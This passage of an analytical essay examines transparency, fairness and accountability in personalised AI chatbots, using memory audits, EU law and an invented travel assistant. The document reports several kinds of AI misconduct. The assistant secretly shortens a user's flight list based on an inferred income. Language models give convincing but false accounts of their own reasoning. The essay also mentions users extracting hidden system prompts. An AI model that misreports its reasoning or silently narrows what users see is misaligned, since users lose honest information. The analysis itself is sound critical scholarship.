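# Transparency, fairness and accountability in personalised AI systems

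## What personalised AI systems do and why these three values

A personalised AI system changes its output according to what it holds or infers about the user. Search engines, online shops and video feeds have long worked this way. Chatbots began to do so when companies gave them memory, which stores facts from earlier conversations for use in later ones. ChatGPT has had memory since April 2024, and OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use the chatbot each week (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, October 2026). In November 2026, Google began letting people connect its payment app, Wallet, to its AI search so that answers can reflect their spending, according to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026).

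Debates about how personalised AI systems should behave usually concern transparency, fairness and accountability. A system is transparent to a given audience if they can get information about it that they can understand and use. Because personalised systems are meant to treat people differently, fairness requires each difference in treatment to be justified, for the purpose at hand, by a difference between the people. Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

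In an invented example, an online travel agency offers its customers a chatbot as a travel assistant. On the same evening, Ruth and Colin both ask it for flights to Lisbon in the first week of May. It shows Colin fourteen flights but shows Ruth only five, all cheap and most with a long stopover, because it has inferred from earlier conversations that she is poor. It does not tell her this, and the five flights look to her like a complete answer.

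### From signal to answer

*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu et al., 2025) describes a personalised system as a function, π: U × C → Y. U is the information the system has about the user, C is the context (the conversation, the place, the time) and Y is the set of possible responses. The maker looks for the π that maximises some measure of success, such as revenue in advertising, sustained engagement in recommendation or access to information in search. A chatbot without personalisation aims at the average over all users, π_s(y|c) = E_u[π_p(y|u,c)], so Ruth and Colin would both get the answer that suits the average customer.

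To fill U, a system first needs signals about the user. Some are explicit, such as stated preferences. Others are implicit, such as the user's writing, demographic details, clicks and purchases. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's sources can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

The system then stores some of this material. ChatGPT's first memory feature relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember an upcoming trip to Singapore. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reviews past chats and writes memories without being asked. The version described in the company's *Dreaming* (June 2026) also updates these memories as time passes, so "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" after the trip.

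The system uses the stored facts to draw inferences, which are conclusions about the user that the user did not state. The facts and inferences together make up the user model, which is everything the system represents about the user, whether as text, a profile or activity inside the neural network.

The system then has to pass the user model to the part that produces the answer. Guan and colleagues distinguish four routes: text in the prompt, a numerical vector that encodes the user, parameters trained for that user, and personal workflows or databases that the model can consult. Google's assistant Gemini searches the user's data and places a selection in the prompt. Venkatachary (2026) explains in *Building Personal Intelligence* that it has to select because one person's emails and photos can exceed the model's context window of a million tokens (fragments of words) by orders of magnitude.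 When a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, the model looks up the booking, the arrival time and past restaurant reservations. A step that Google calls "context packing" then condenses the findings and places them in the context window.

A simple scoring rule from the survey by Guan and colleagues shows how a user's profile changes the output. The user has a vector p of attitudes, each between −1 and 1, and every candidate response has a vector r of ratings that is the same for everybody. A response's score is the dot product of p and r. For example, if flights are rated on cheapness and speed, a stopover flight might rate (0.9, 0.2) and a direct one (0.3, 0.9). If the assistant gives Ruth the attitudes (0.9, 0.1), the stopover flight scores 0.83 and the direct flight 0.36. If Colin's attitudes are (0.2, 0.8), the stopover flight scores 0.34 and the direct flight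 0.78. The flights' ratings are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from p, which the assistant guessed in Ruth's case.

OpenAI illustrates the last step by answering one request with and without memory. The user wants help with a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. The answer without memory is a tour of Marina Bay, the old neighbourhoods and the food halls. When ChatGPT uses memory, it favours wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and quiet dinners, and advises against food halls on the first night because the user dislikes cramped seating. This is a company's demonstration of its own product, and it is flattering because the personalised answer includes its reasons and lists what to skip, which the mechanism does not guarantee. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT can also use memory to word its web searches, so personal details may narrow the material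 before the model starts writing. If the travel assistant searched for "cheap flights to Lisbon" on Ruth's behalf, the results might have left out more expensive flights.

### Memory is one thing, inference another

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, distinguish two successive hops. The first extracts facts from what the user wrote, and the second uses general knowledge about the world to derive further attributes from those facts. In their example, a woman asks a chatbot to draft a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. The system can store the request as a fact. A language model can also plausibly infer her role at work, her relationship with the manager and something about her health, though she mentioned none of them.

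The distinction matters because a memory can be accurate while the inference from it is wrong. Suppose Ruth once asked about overnight coaches and another time about help with debts. Both memories are correct, but a system might wrongly infer from them that she is short of money. The debts were her brother's, and she took the coach because she dislikes flying at night. Google has found this kind of error in testing, where a receipt for heavy metal tickets can lead the model to recommend concerts to someone who bought them for a brother's birthday. Venkatachary also describes the reverse error, in which the model applies a sound inference where it isn't relevant. For example, a user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary of coffee shops.

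Products do not clearly separate stored facts from inferences. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* uses the term "insights" for what ChatGPT gathers from past chats, and a summary that a model writes in the background may well mix facts with conclusions. A system can also make a new inference while answering and store nothing. Some inferences need hardly any memory of the person. *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, 2020) points out that systems using collaborative filtering, which predicts one user's tastes from the behaviour of similar users, can build a fairly accurate profile of somebody who has shared very little.

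### What the user asked for

Users can request personalisation by writing custom instructions, which tell the chatbot what to know and how to respond, or by asking it to save a memory with a message that begins "remember that". Ruth, by contrast, asked only for flights, and the assistant shortened the list without being asked to.

Much of current practice falls between these. Google leaves the connections between Gemini and a user's other apps off by default, so each user chooses whether to give the model access to Gmail or Photos. Turning on a connection is real consent to the use of that data, but much weaker consent to any particular conclusion, since few people can foresee what a model will infer from ten years of email. Ruth may have turned memory on to avoid retyping her home airport, and doing so was not a request to see fewer flights. If she had written "keep it cheap", the same five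 flights would have been a reasonable response, and the assistant would not have needed to infer anything about her income.

### Chatbots and recommenders

Milano and colleagues describe a recommender as a system that takes information about a user's preferences and predicts how that user would rate or rank a set of items. Other people have already made these items, such as films, news stories or hotel rooms, and the recommender mostly moves them up or down. A chatbot writes its own text, so it can adapt the choice of facts, the order of the reasons, the tone and the level of difficulty, all within a single response.

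This makes a chatbot's adaptation harder to notice. Users can usually still find a film that a recommender demotes by scrolling or searching the catalogue, but a written answer that lists five flights has no further results to browse. However, Ruth can ask a chatbot whether there are other flights or correct a mistake in plain words, though Google admits that its model sometimes misses such corrections. The travel assistant is both kinds of system, since it ranks what airlines offer and then writes about the result in its own words. The same is true of any chatbot that searches the web.

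### The parties

Ruth is the user. The developer is the company that trained the language model, and the deployer is the travel agency that put the model into a product and chose what it should remember. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The airlines are content providers, and they also have a stake in Ruth's list because an airline left off it loses a possible sale.

Chatbots have only recently begun to carry advertisements. OpenAI started testing them in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, and by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the advertising service covered 89 countries. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the advertisements appear below the answer, the system selects them from the current conversation and, with the relevant settings on, from past chats and memory, and advertisers receive only aggregate figures such as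 total views. The company says that advertisements do not influence answers. It has since begun testing "Sponsored Agents", introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026), which let a user who clicks an advertisement start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. Users do seem to care who uses information about them. Monteiro and colleagues had 18 regular ChatGPT users judge 215 inferences from their own chat histories, and the participants were markedly less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the provider doing so, although the sample is too small to estimate the size of the difference.

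The last party does not use the product. Ruth's brother appears in her chats as a man with debts, but he has no account or settings page and probably does not know that she has mentioned him. Research that starts from the user tends to leave out people like him. Torkamaan, Tahaei and colleagues (2024) criticise this limitation of their own field in *The Role of Human-Centered AI in User Modeling, Adaptation, and Personalization*.

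### Why transparency, fairness and accountability

Transparency, fairness and accountability became prominent largely through the many AI ethics guidelines published in the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 guidelines, 88% of them from after 2016, and grouped their contents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) found fairness in 17 guidelines and transparency in 15, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the sample.

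Jobin and colleagues report convergence on five principles, so the counts alone do not explain a list of exactly three. Non-maleficence, the duty to avoid harm, also appeared in 60 of the 84 documents, and the figure for responsibility combines accountability with liability and "acting with integrity". The list is shorter partly because a research community had already used the three words as its name. One of the 84 documents comes from this group, called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning. The three values are also connected, since many guidelines recommend transparency as a means to fairness, and both seem to presuppose that someone is accountable for the system.

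The guidelines agreed on the words but disagreed a good deal on the substance. They rarely defined accountability, and they named developers, designers, institutions or whole industries as the party that should bear it. Rich countries were heavily overrepresented in the sample, which had no document from an African or South American country in its own right. The sample also predates chatbots with memory, so the guidelines were not written for systems that give each user a different answer.

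Torkamaan and colleagues write about personalisation, but their framework does not give transparency, fairness and accountability special status. The framework has four dimensions: the perspective from which someone examines a system, the actors it affects, the values at stake, and the degree to which the system realises each value. It lists nine groups of values side by side and connects most of them to basic human values, building on a list by the philosopher William Frankena.

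| Values for the system | Basic human values behind them |
|---|---|
| Security, privacy, safety | Peace, security, freedom, honour, good reputation |
| Equity, fairness, controlled bias | Just distribution of goods and evils; moral virtue |
| Transparency, explainability | Understanding |
| Reliability, accountability, auditability | Peace and security, truth, and the realisation of the other values |
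| Health | Health and strength |
| Human growth, reflective responsiveness | Happiness, friendship, achievement, self-expression |
| User experience | Satisfaction, novelty, aesthetic experience |
| Autonomy | Freedom, power, self-expression, achievement |
| Functionality | None in particular; the other values depend on it |

The dimension of perspective matters most in a case like Ruth's. A technology-centred examination would compare the length of the lists that richer and poorer customers receive. A user-centred one would ask Ruth whether she was satisfied, and she might well say yes, since she doesn't know which flights she wasn't shown. The human-centric perspective, as Torkamaan and colleagues call it, adds the law, the airlines and the brother. The future-centric one covers the effects on society if poorer people see a narrower range of options for years. The framework lays out the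 values but does not rank them, and they often conflict. For instance, checking for unfair treatment may require more sensitive data about users, which would reduce their privacy.

### Worth having for itself, or for its effects

Frankena's list contains intrinsic values, which are worth having for themselves. An instrumental value is worth having for its effects, as a smoke alarm is. Many goods, including understanding, are both.

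One way to tell the two apart is to remove the effects and see whether any value remains. Suppose the assistant had noted that Ruth was poor but ignored the note, so that her list was as long as Colin's. Someone who thinks she could still complain about the secret note values transparency for its own sake, while someone who thinks she has nothing to complain about values it only for its effects. Jobin and colleagues cite an argument for the second view, on which transparency is "a proethical condition for enabling or impairing other ethical practices or principles". They suggest that this might partly explain why transparency tops the count, which is plausible because people who disagree about ends can still want the same means.

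Fairness has a stronger claim to intrinsic worth. If Ruth would have picked one of the five cheap flights anyway, the short list left her no worse off, yet many people would say that the agency wronged her. Milano and colleagues allow for this view by distinguishing damage to someone's interests from a violation of their rights, and by counting exposure to risk as a possible wrong even if no harm follows. They compare this to the case of a negligent doctor whose patient recovers. A strict consequentialist, for whom only outcomes count, would reply that the practice is bad because it will hurt other customers, and that Ruth herself lost nothing.

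Accountability seems valuable mostly for its effects. Torkamaan and colleagues see its main purpose as preventing bad outcomes and correcting those that occur. One can also argue that recognising that a person is owed an explanation is a way of respecting her, whatever the explanation achieves.

Whether transparency is only a tool or an intrinsic value matters in practice. If it is only a tool, a disclosure that no user reads is worthless, and disclosing to an outside inspector who does read it may serve users better. An intrinsic value cannot be substituted in this way, so giving some of it up is a loss even if it is the right choice.

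In the travel agency's case, these values raise concrete questions. Can Ruth find out that the assistant inferred she was poor and shortened her list as a result? Is a lack of money a relevant difference between her and Colin when the task is to list flights? If it is not, who owes her an explanation, the agency or the company that trained the model, and what happens to them if the explanation is bad? Privacy raises the earlier question of whether the assistant should have made that inference at all, and autonomy concerns whether the choice of flight was still hers.

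## What transparency means when a system adapts to its user

Suppose the travel agency's privacy policy contains the sentence "We use information about you to make our results more relevant". The sentence is true and public, and Ruth accepted it when she opened her account. Whether it makes the assistant transparent depends on what information the sentence gives, who that information is for and why that person needs it.

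Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, build their definition on these three questions. They define transparency as a state of affairs in which an audience A can get enough information about some X to serve a purpose P. The information must be available (it exists), accessible (A can find and obtain it), understandable to A, and relevant (it answers the question A is asking).

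Any of these conditions can fail in Ruth's case. If the model, while generating the answer, inferred that she was poor but stored nothing, there may be no record to disclose. If the agency keeps a log but refuses to show it to customers, the information is available but not accessible. Ruth could not understand a log of numerical vectors, and a readable list of her past questions would not explain why she saw five flights.

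### To whom, and for what use

The same information can be clear to one audience and opaque to another. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of log-probabilities, which record how likely a language model rated each word fragment it wrote. An engineer can read them as signs of uncertainty, but they mean nothing to a compliance officer who has to certify whether the model invents medical claims. In the travel case, a single document is unlikely to serve every audience, because Ruth wants to know whether to look elsewhere for flights, a regulator wants to know whether the agency treats poorer customers worse, and an airline wants to know why its flights are missing.

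Hayes and colleagues also separate three causes of opacity. A company may keep a system secret, the audience may lack the technical skill to understand it, or the system may be too complex even for experts. An organisation could choose to end the secrecy, and clearer writing would help with the lack of skill, but neither step would make a neural network simple.

Scholars disagree about whether transparency has to be deliberate. *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems* (Schelenz, Segal and Gal, 2020) defines it as a practice of system design in which the designer discloses understandable information to users about why and how the system produces an outcome. Hayes and colleagues object to such definitions because leaks can make an organisation more transparent against its will. Their view fits chatbots better, since much of what the public knows about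 these systems' hidden instructions comes from users who extracted them. The definition by Schelenz and colleagues is more useful for assigning duties, because only a practice can be made someone's responsibility.

### What there is to disclose

A personalised system gives its maker at least five things to disclose, and each is useful to the user in a different way.

| Information | In Ruth's case | What she could do with it |
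|---|---|---|
| The data held | Questions about overnight coaches and help with debts | Delete or correct a record |
| The inferences drawn | She is short of money | Explain that the debts were her brother's |
| Their effect on this answer | The list is nine flights shorter than Colin's | Ask for the full list |
| The goal the system optimises | For instance, the most bookings | Decide how far to rely on the ranking |
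| Who paid | For instance, an airline that pays commission | Discount the recommendation |

Companies tend to disclose most fully what data goes into personalisation. Schelenz and colleagues turned their definition into a checklist of 23 questions and applied it to five services, using one author's accounts. Facebook fully satisfied two of the five questions about input data, because it told users that it collected data for personalisation and which data it collected. It fully satisfied none of the four questions about processing, and it only partly explained why a user received a particular item. These results are from 2020 and reflect the judgement of three people, so they are weak evidence about Facebook today. The pattern is still plausible, because a company can describe its data once for everybody, whereas the effect on an answer differs from user to user.

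A chatbot's goal is partly written in its system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or deployer that takes precedence over what the user types. The travel agency might have written "favour low fares for customers on a budget" there, which Ruth would easily understand. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) report in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that most providers keep these prompts confidential and instruct the model not to reveal them. They surveyed 109 users, who overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts. Providers have reasons for secrecy, such as protecting their methods and preventing users from getting round safety rules, but revealing an instruction to favour low fares would not create a safety problem.

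### Disclosure, explanation, inspectability and publication

Disclosure means providing information, whether or not it answers a question. An explanation gives the reasons for an outcome. A user learns more from an explanation such as "We left out the more expensive flights because we think price matters most to you" than from a disclosure such as "We hold 212 records about you."

Inspectability is the user's ability to see and correct the user model. Researchers have tested displays built for this purpose. Inspectability does not guarantee an explanation. Ruth could open her memory page, find an accurate note about overnight coaches and still not learn that the assistant had drawn a conclusion from it. She might also get an honest explanation from a system that gives her no way to correct anything.

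Publishing source code or technical documentation mainly helps experts, and personalisation limits what even they can learn from it. An expert who read the code of the simple scoring rule would find the same multiplication for Ruth and Colin. Their lists differ because their attitudes differ, and those attitudes are data that do not appear in the code.

### The argument that transparency is only a means

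The view that transparency matters only for its effects goes back largely to *The ethics of information transparency* (Turilli and Floridi, 2009).

1. Disclosure can be morally neutral. An operating system that announces a new e-mail discloses something, and no ethical question arises.
2. When disclosure does matter morally, it matters because of its relation to some other principle. Accountability, safety, welfare and informed consent depend on information. Privacy, anonymity and copyright regulate its flow, and disclosure supports them by showing people what the restrictions are.
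3. Disclosure can also damage the same principles, if the information is false, partial or excessive.
4. Something that is sometimes neutral, sometimes harmful and otherwise good only through other principles is not an ethical principle itself. Turilli and Floridi do not state this premise, but the argument needs it.

They conclude that transparency is only a "pro-ethical condition", a phrase that Jobin and colleagues cite. They add that an organisation should disclose both its information and how it produced that information. Accounts are of little use to a reader who cannot tell how the accountants collected and interpreted the figures. Similarly, the agency should tell Ruth both that it considers her short of money and that it concluded this from two old questions, because otherwise she cannot see how weak the evidence is.

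The second premise is doubtful. The e-mail notice shows that some disclosures have no value in themselves, but it does not follow that none do. Information about how somebody is treating you is the most likely to be valuable in itself.

### Whether people are owed knowledge of how they are treated

Rubel, Castro and Pham use two American cases to defend a claim to such knowledge in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a job at the Red Cross because a background-check company had confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced a drug charge. Carmen Arroyo wanted her severely injured son to move into her flat. A screening product called CrimSAFE reported a disqualifying criminal record without giving any details, and the building's manager turned him away, although he had never been convicted of a crime.

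Both women suffered material harm. Rubel and colleagues argue that the women also suffered a separate "informational wrong", because nobody told them what had happened in time or in enough detail. Part of this wrong concerns practical agency, the ability to act on one's values. Taylor needed to know about the mix-up so that she could challenge it. The other part concerns cognitive agency, the ability to understand one's own situation and decide what to think of it. Arroyo had a claim to an explanation even after it was too late to act on it. Rubel and colleagues compare this to a kind lie, which wrongs the person deceived even if it changes nothing she does.

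Rubel and colleagues limit the claim to systems that affect significant parts of someone's life, and they allow other considerations to override it. Selecting five flights to Lisbon for Ruth would hardly qualify, but the claim would be stronger if the same inference about her also determined which jobs or flats she saw.

Turilli and Floridi can reply that the information still serves another principle, autonomy. This saves the second premise, but if the purpose is Ruth's own understanding of her situation, the agency can no longer explain itself to an inspector instead of to her. Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, goes further and argues that explanations are valuable in themselves because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanising. He offers separate arguments from participation, knowledge and actualisation.

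By contrast, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision, because such a right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor means to its end. They object to the demand for reasons, but Ruth could decide whether to search elsewhere if she knew only that the assistant had shortened her list. The agency could tell her this without explaining how the model works.

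### Seeing without knowing

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018), the best-known critique of transparency, describes ten limits of the ideal. Several concern how seeing a system differs from understanding it. Looking inside a system does not reveal why it behaves as it does, and sometimes even its builders cannot tell. An organisation can hide the important page among thousands of unimportant ones. Professionals may guard their expertise while appearing open. A snapshot of a system also goes out of date, which matters a good deal for chatbots. Neumann and colleagues found that xAI changed the published system prompt of its chatbot Grok three times between 9 and 15 July 2025, adding and removing instructions about politically incorrect claims.

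The remaining limits arise after disclosure. Exposure changes little if the party exposed has nothing to fear from it. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, whose industry has continued despite many calls for openness. Disclosure can also hurt vulnerable people by revealing things about them. It does not reliably create trust, and it leaves individuals to find, read and interpret the information themselves. People debating disclosure also tend to argue as if complete secrecy and complete openness were the only options.

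The definition by Hayes and colleagues answers some of these objections. If transparency requires information that the audience can understand and use, then flooding people with documents is not transparency, and companies no longer have to choose between disclosing everything and nothing, because each audience needs different information. But this reply partly just redefines the word, and companies that promise transparency may go on delivering documents.

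The technical limit is less serious than it looks, because an explanation can be useful without describing the inside of a model. The agency could run Ruth's request again without the inference about money and tell her what changed. The burden on individuals is a reason to give some of the information to experts who act for them. A user who learns that her list was secretly shortened ought to trust the assistant less, so a loss of trust can be a sign that the disclosure worked. I see no comparable reply to the point about power. If nobody can impose consequences on the agency, better information will not change its conduct, and the remedy has to be accountability.

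In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen also worries that people who must justify themselves to the public may invent reasons that sound acceptable or, worse in his view, stop acting on expert reasons that outsiders cannot follow. An experienced travel agent might know that a certain connection often fails in May without being able to prove it. A rule that allowed only reasons every customer could check would exclude that knowledge. The worry is weaker for Ruth's list, since "we think you are poor" takes no expertise to understand.

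### Three hard cases

The sentence in the agency's privacy policy is accurate, but it does not help Ruth decide whether to look for more flights, so the system is not transparent to her for that purpose. The same sentence may be enough for a regulator who only wants to establish that the agency personalises its results. A clear notice beside the flight list that customers ignore is a different case. Hayes and colleagues define transparency by the absence of barriers to knowledge, so the ignored notice would count as transparent even if it did no good.

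**A disclosed attempt to manipulate.** Suppose the assistant has inferred that Ruth decides badly under time pressure, so it shows her a countdown clock. The agency explains this in plain words next to the clock. The practice is transparent, because the information meets every condition, but it is still objectionable. This is the right result, because if every transparent practice were acceptable, companies could excuse anything by announcing it. Ruth may feel hurried by the clock even if she knows why it is there, which is a problem for accounts of manipulation that require a hidden influence. Schelenz and colleagues describe manipulation in this way, which suggests that the notice would turn the clock into ordinary persuasion.

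**A user cannot see what others were shown.** Suppose Ruth can read her data, the inference and an explanation of her list. To know whether the agency treats her fairly, she also needs a comparison with Colin. The agency cannot simply show her Colin's list, because that would reveal something about him, but it could tell her how many flights she would have seen without the inference. It could also offer proof that its system applies the same rules to everybody, even if outsiders cannot observe the rules. Hayes and colleagues, borrowing from other scholars, call this consistency transparency. But the agency could apply the rule "show fewer flights to poor customers" with perfect consistency. The definition still holds in this case as long as X can be a relation between people as well as a fact about one of them.

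### How European law answers the three questions

European Union law contains several transparency duties, and they differ in what a company must disclose, to whom and for what use.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to requiring an individual explanation. Articles 13 and 14 require a company to inform people when it collects data from them or obtains data about them elsewhere. Article 15 lets a person ask what data the company holds about them. All three also require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decisions that Article 22 covers, which are those made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone.

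The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), often called the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit insufficient. The contract would have cost ten euros a month, according to *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* on the legal commentary site CDBF. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

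The company does not have to hand over its algorithm, and giving the customer a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

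It is doubtful whether Ruth could use this ruling. The small phone contract suggests that a decision can count even if it involves little money. But the phone company refused to deal with its customer at all, whereas Ruth can still book a flight. If the shorter list has no "similarly significant" effect, she can still ask for her data, which should include the inference about money, but she has a much weaker claim to learn how that inference affected the list.

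The Digital Services Act covers recommenders whether or not their effects are significant. Article 27 requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. These terms are written for all users at once, so a platform can comply by writing that it considers "past activity and likely budget". Ruth would learn that budget can affect recommendations, but not that it affected her list. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Users can then make the comparison themselves, roughly, by switching personalisation off and seeing what changes. The Act also gives researchers access to some platform data, and separate consumer rules deal with personalised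 prices.

Courts have begun to enforce users' right to choose a feed that does not rely on profiling. In October 2025, in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make such a feed easily accessible to Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram, and to keep that setting when they close the app. Before the ruling, the apps returned users to the profiled feed, so people had to keep choosing the alternative.

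Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also sets duties on synthetic content, deepfakes and emotion recognition. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but kept the chatbot duty. Article 50 does not require companies to disclose personalisation. The travel agency could meet the chatbot duty with the line "You are chatting with an AI assistant", and Ruth would still have no reason to suspect that Colin's list was longer than hers.

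## Letting people see and correct what the system believes about them

If the travel assistant let Ruth see what it believes about her, she could find the inference and correct it herself. A settings page would be enough only if it showed the information that shapes the answers she gets, and if her corrections reached the part of the system that writes those answers.

### Why asking the chatbot is a poor substitute

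The simplest way to inspect a chatbot would be to ask it. OpenAI recommends that users who want more detail than ChatGPT's memory page offers "just chat with the model". This can work for stored facts. If the system has put a note about overnight coaches in the prompt, the model can repeat it.

Asking why the chatbot gave a certain answer is less reliable. A language model generates an explanation as it generates any other text, so the explanation may not match the computation behind the earlier answer. If Ruth asked why she got five flights, "these offer the best value" would be a plausible reply whether or not the chatbot had shortened the list because of an inference about her income. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which language models gave convincing but false accounts of their own reasoning.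 That research tested models from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't show how often current chatbots do this.

Users cannot easily spot a false explanation either. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites an earlier finding that even unfaithful explanations increased people's trust in an AI system. Ruth might therefore trust the list more after the exchange without understanding it any better.

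### What ChatGPT saved about its users

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ChatGPT's memory using data that 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, had requested under the GDPR and donated. The data recorded each time ChatGPT saved a memory, so the researchers could match each memory to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories across 65 of the 80 users.

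To learn how many of these the users had requested, the researchers searched the triggering messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. A keyword search misses requests with unusual wording, but it would have to miss a great many to change the result much.

OpenAI's rules allowed ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked, but some of what it saved seems to conflict with the company's statements. OpenAI says on a help page that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. Dash and colleagues found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of the memories, and data from the law's specially protected categories, most often about health, in 7%. ChatGPT had saved health information about 35%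 of the participants.

Psychological content appeared in 52% of the memories. This category covers any reference to what a person wants, feels, believes or otherwise has in mind. One entry recorded that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family. Another recorded that a user relied on ChatGPT's advice partly because of "financial constraints", which is close to the conclusion the travel assistant drew about Ruth. But nearly three quarters of the psychological entries concerned desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, such as wanting to visit Lisbon.

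The language model GPT-4o assigned these labels. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, its labels for personal data matched theirs 74% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time, so the 28% figure is approximate. Agreement on psychological content was much higher, at 93%, which makes the 52% figure fairly reliable, although the category is loosely defined.

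Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded" in what users wrote, which they take as a sign of accuracy. The figure is actually the average share of a memory's words that also occurred in the user's history, and it fell to 47% when the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it. Word overlap is a weak test of truth, because a system could build the false sentence "Ruth has debts" entirely from words Ruth typed. The history also included earlier memories, so an old mistake could count as support for a new one.

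In a second, more informative check, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Some low-rated memories came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see, so the true share of unsupported memories may be lower.

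In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) audited health information in the chats and memories of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The donated histories ran until February 2026 and contained 179,057 conversations and 7,051 memories. Zaman and Hoque searched for memory commands in four languages, allowing for some typing errors, and found that ChatGPT had saved 95% of the memories without being asked. Two samples from different parts of the world have now given almost the same result, which makes this the best-supported finding about ChatGPT's saved memories.

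The audit's figures on health are less reliable. An open language model, Llama 3.3, labelled 41% of the memories as health disclosures. It also scored 82% of them "no risk", a score reserved in its instructions for text without personal health data. The second result implies that at most 18% of the memories contained health data, which conflicts with the first. Much of the gap probably comes from a category for age, gender and occupation, which made up 62% of the supposed health disclosures. The model was also instructed to assume that any symptom was the user's own unless the user said otherwise. The travel assistant made the same assumption when it attributed the brother's debts to Ruth.

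Zaman and Hoque argue that memory turns passing symptoms into lasting traits and disproportionately keeps the most sensitive material. Their examples support the first claim. ChatGPT, for example, stored what may have been a short illness as a persistent cough with an evening fever. The second claim is not supported by their counts, since symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memories, and the share of high-risk entries was 3.6% in both.

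Both studies describe a list of saved memories that users could read entry by entry. The list was incomplete from April 2025, when ChatGPT began to draw on past chats outside it as well. By September 2026, according to Zaman and Hoque, ChatGPT showed a summary by default instead of individual entries, and the data export no longer seemed to contain the memories. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may omit details. Users can switch back to the list, but those who keep the default see less than the donors in these studies could. Outside researchers can also no longer easily repeat the audits.

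### Reading the user model inside the network

A memory page also misses any view of the user that a language model forms while it processes the conversation. Chen and colleagues looked for such a user model in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. Each layer of this model represents a piece of text as 5,120 numbers, called activations. The researchers read them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers of the form

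p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩).

Here x stands for the activations and θ for the weights that the probe learns. The angle brackets denote the dot product, as in the scoring rule for flights, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. A probe for low socioeconomic status gives a high p if the activations resemble those from conversations with poorer users.

To train the probes, the researchers needed conversations with users whose characteristics were known, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations, playing users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" after each conversation and trained the probes on the activations at its last word. The best probes identified the right group in 94% to 98% of the conversations held back from training.

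A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations changed the answers. They replaced the activations x with x + Nv, where v is a vector from a second set of probes and N sets the strength of the change. This shifted the model's representation of the user towards one group, such as people of high or low socioeconomic status. For each attribute, they asked the model 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, and produced two answers to each question by shifting the representation in opposite directions. GPT-4 matched the answers to the groups correctly in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the attribute.

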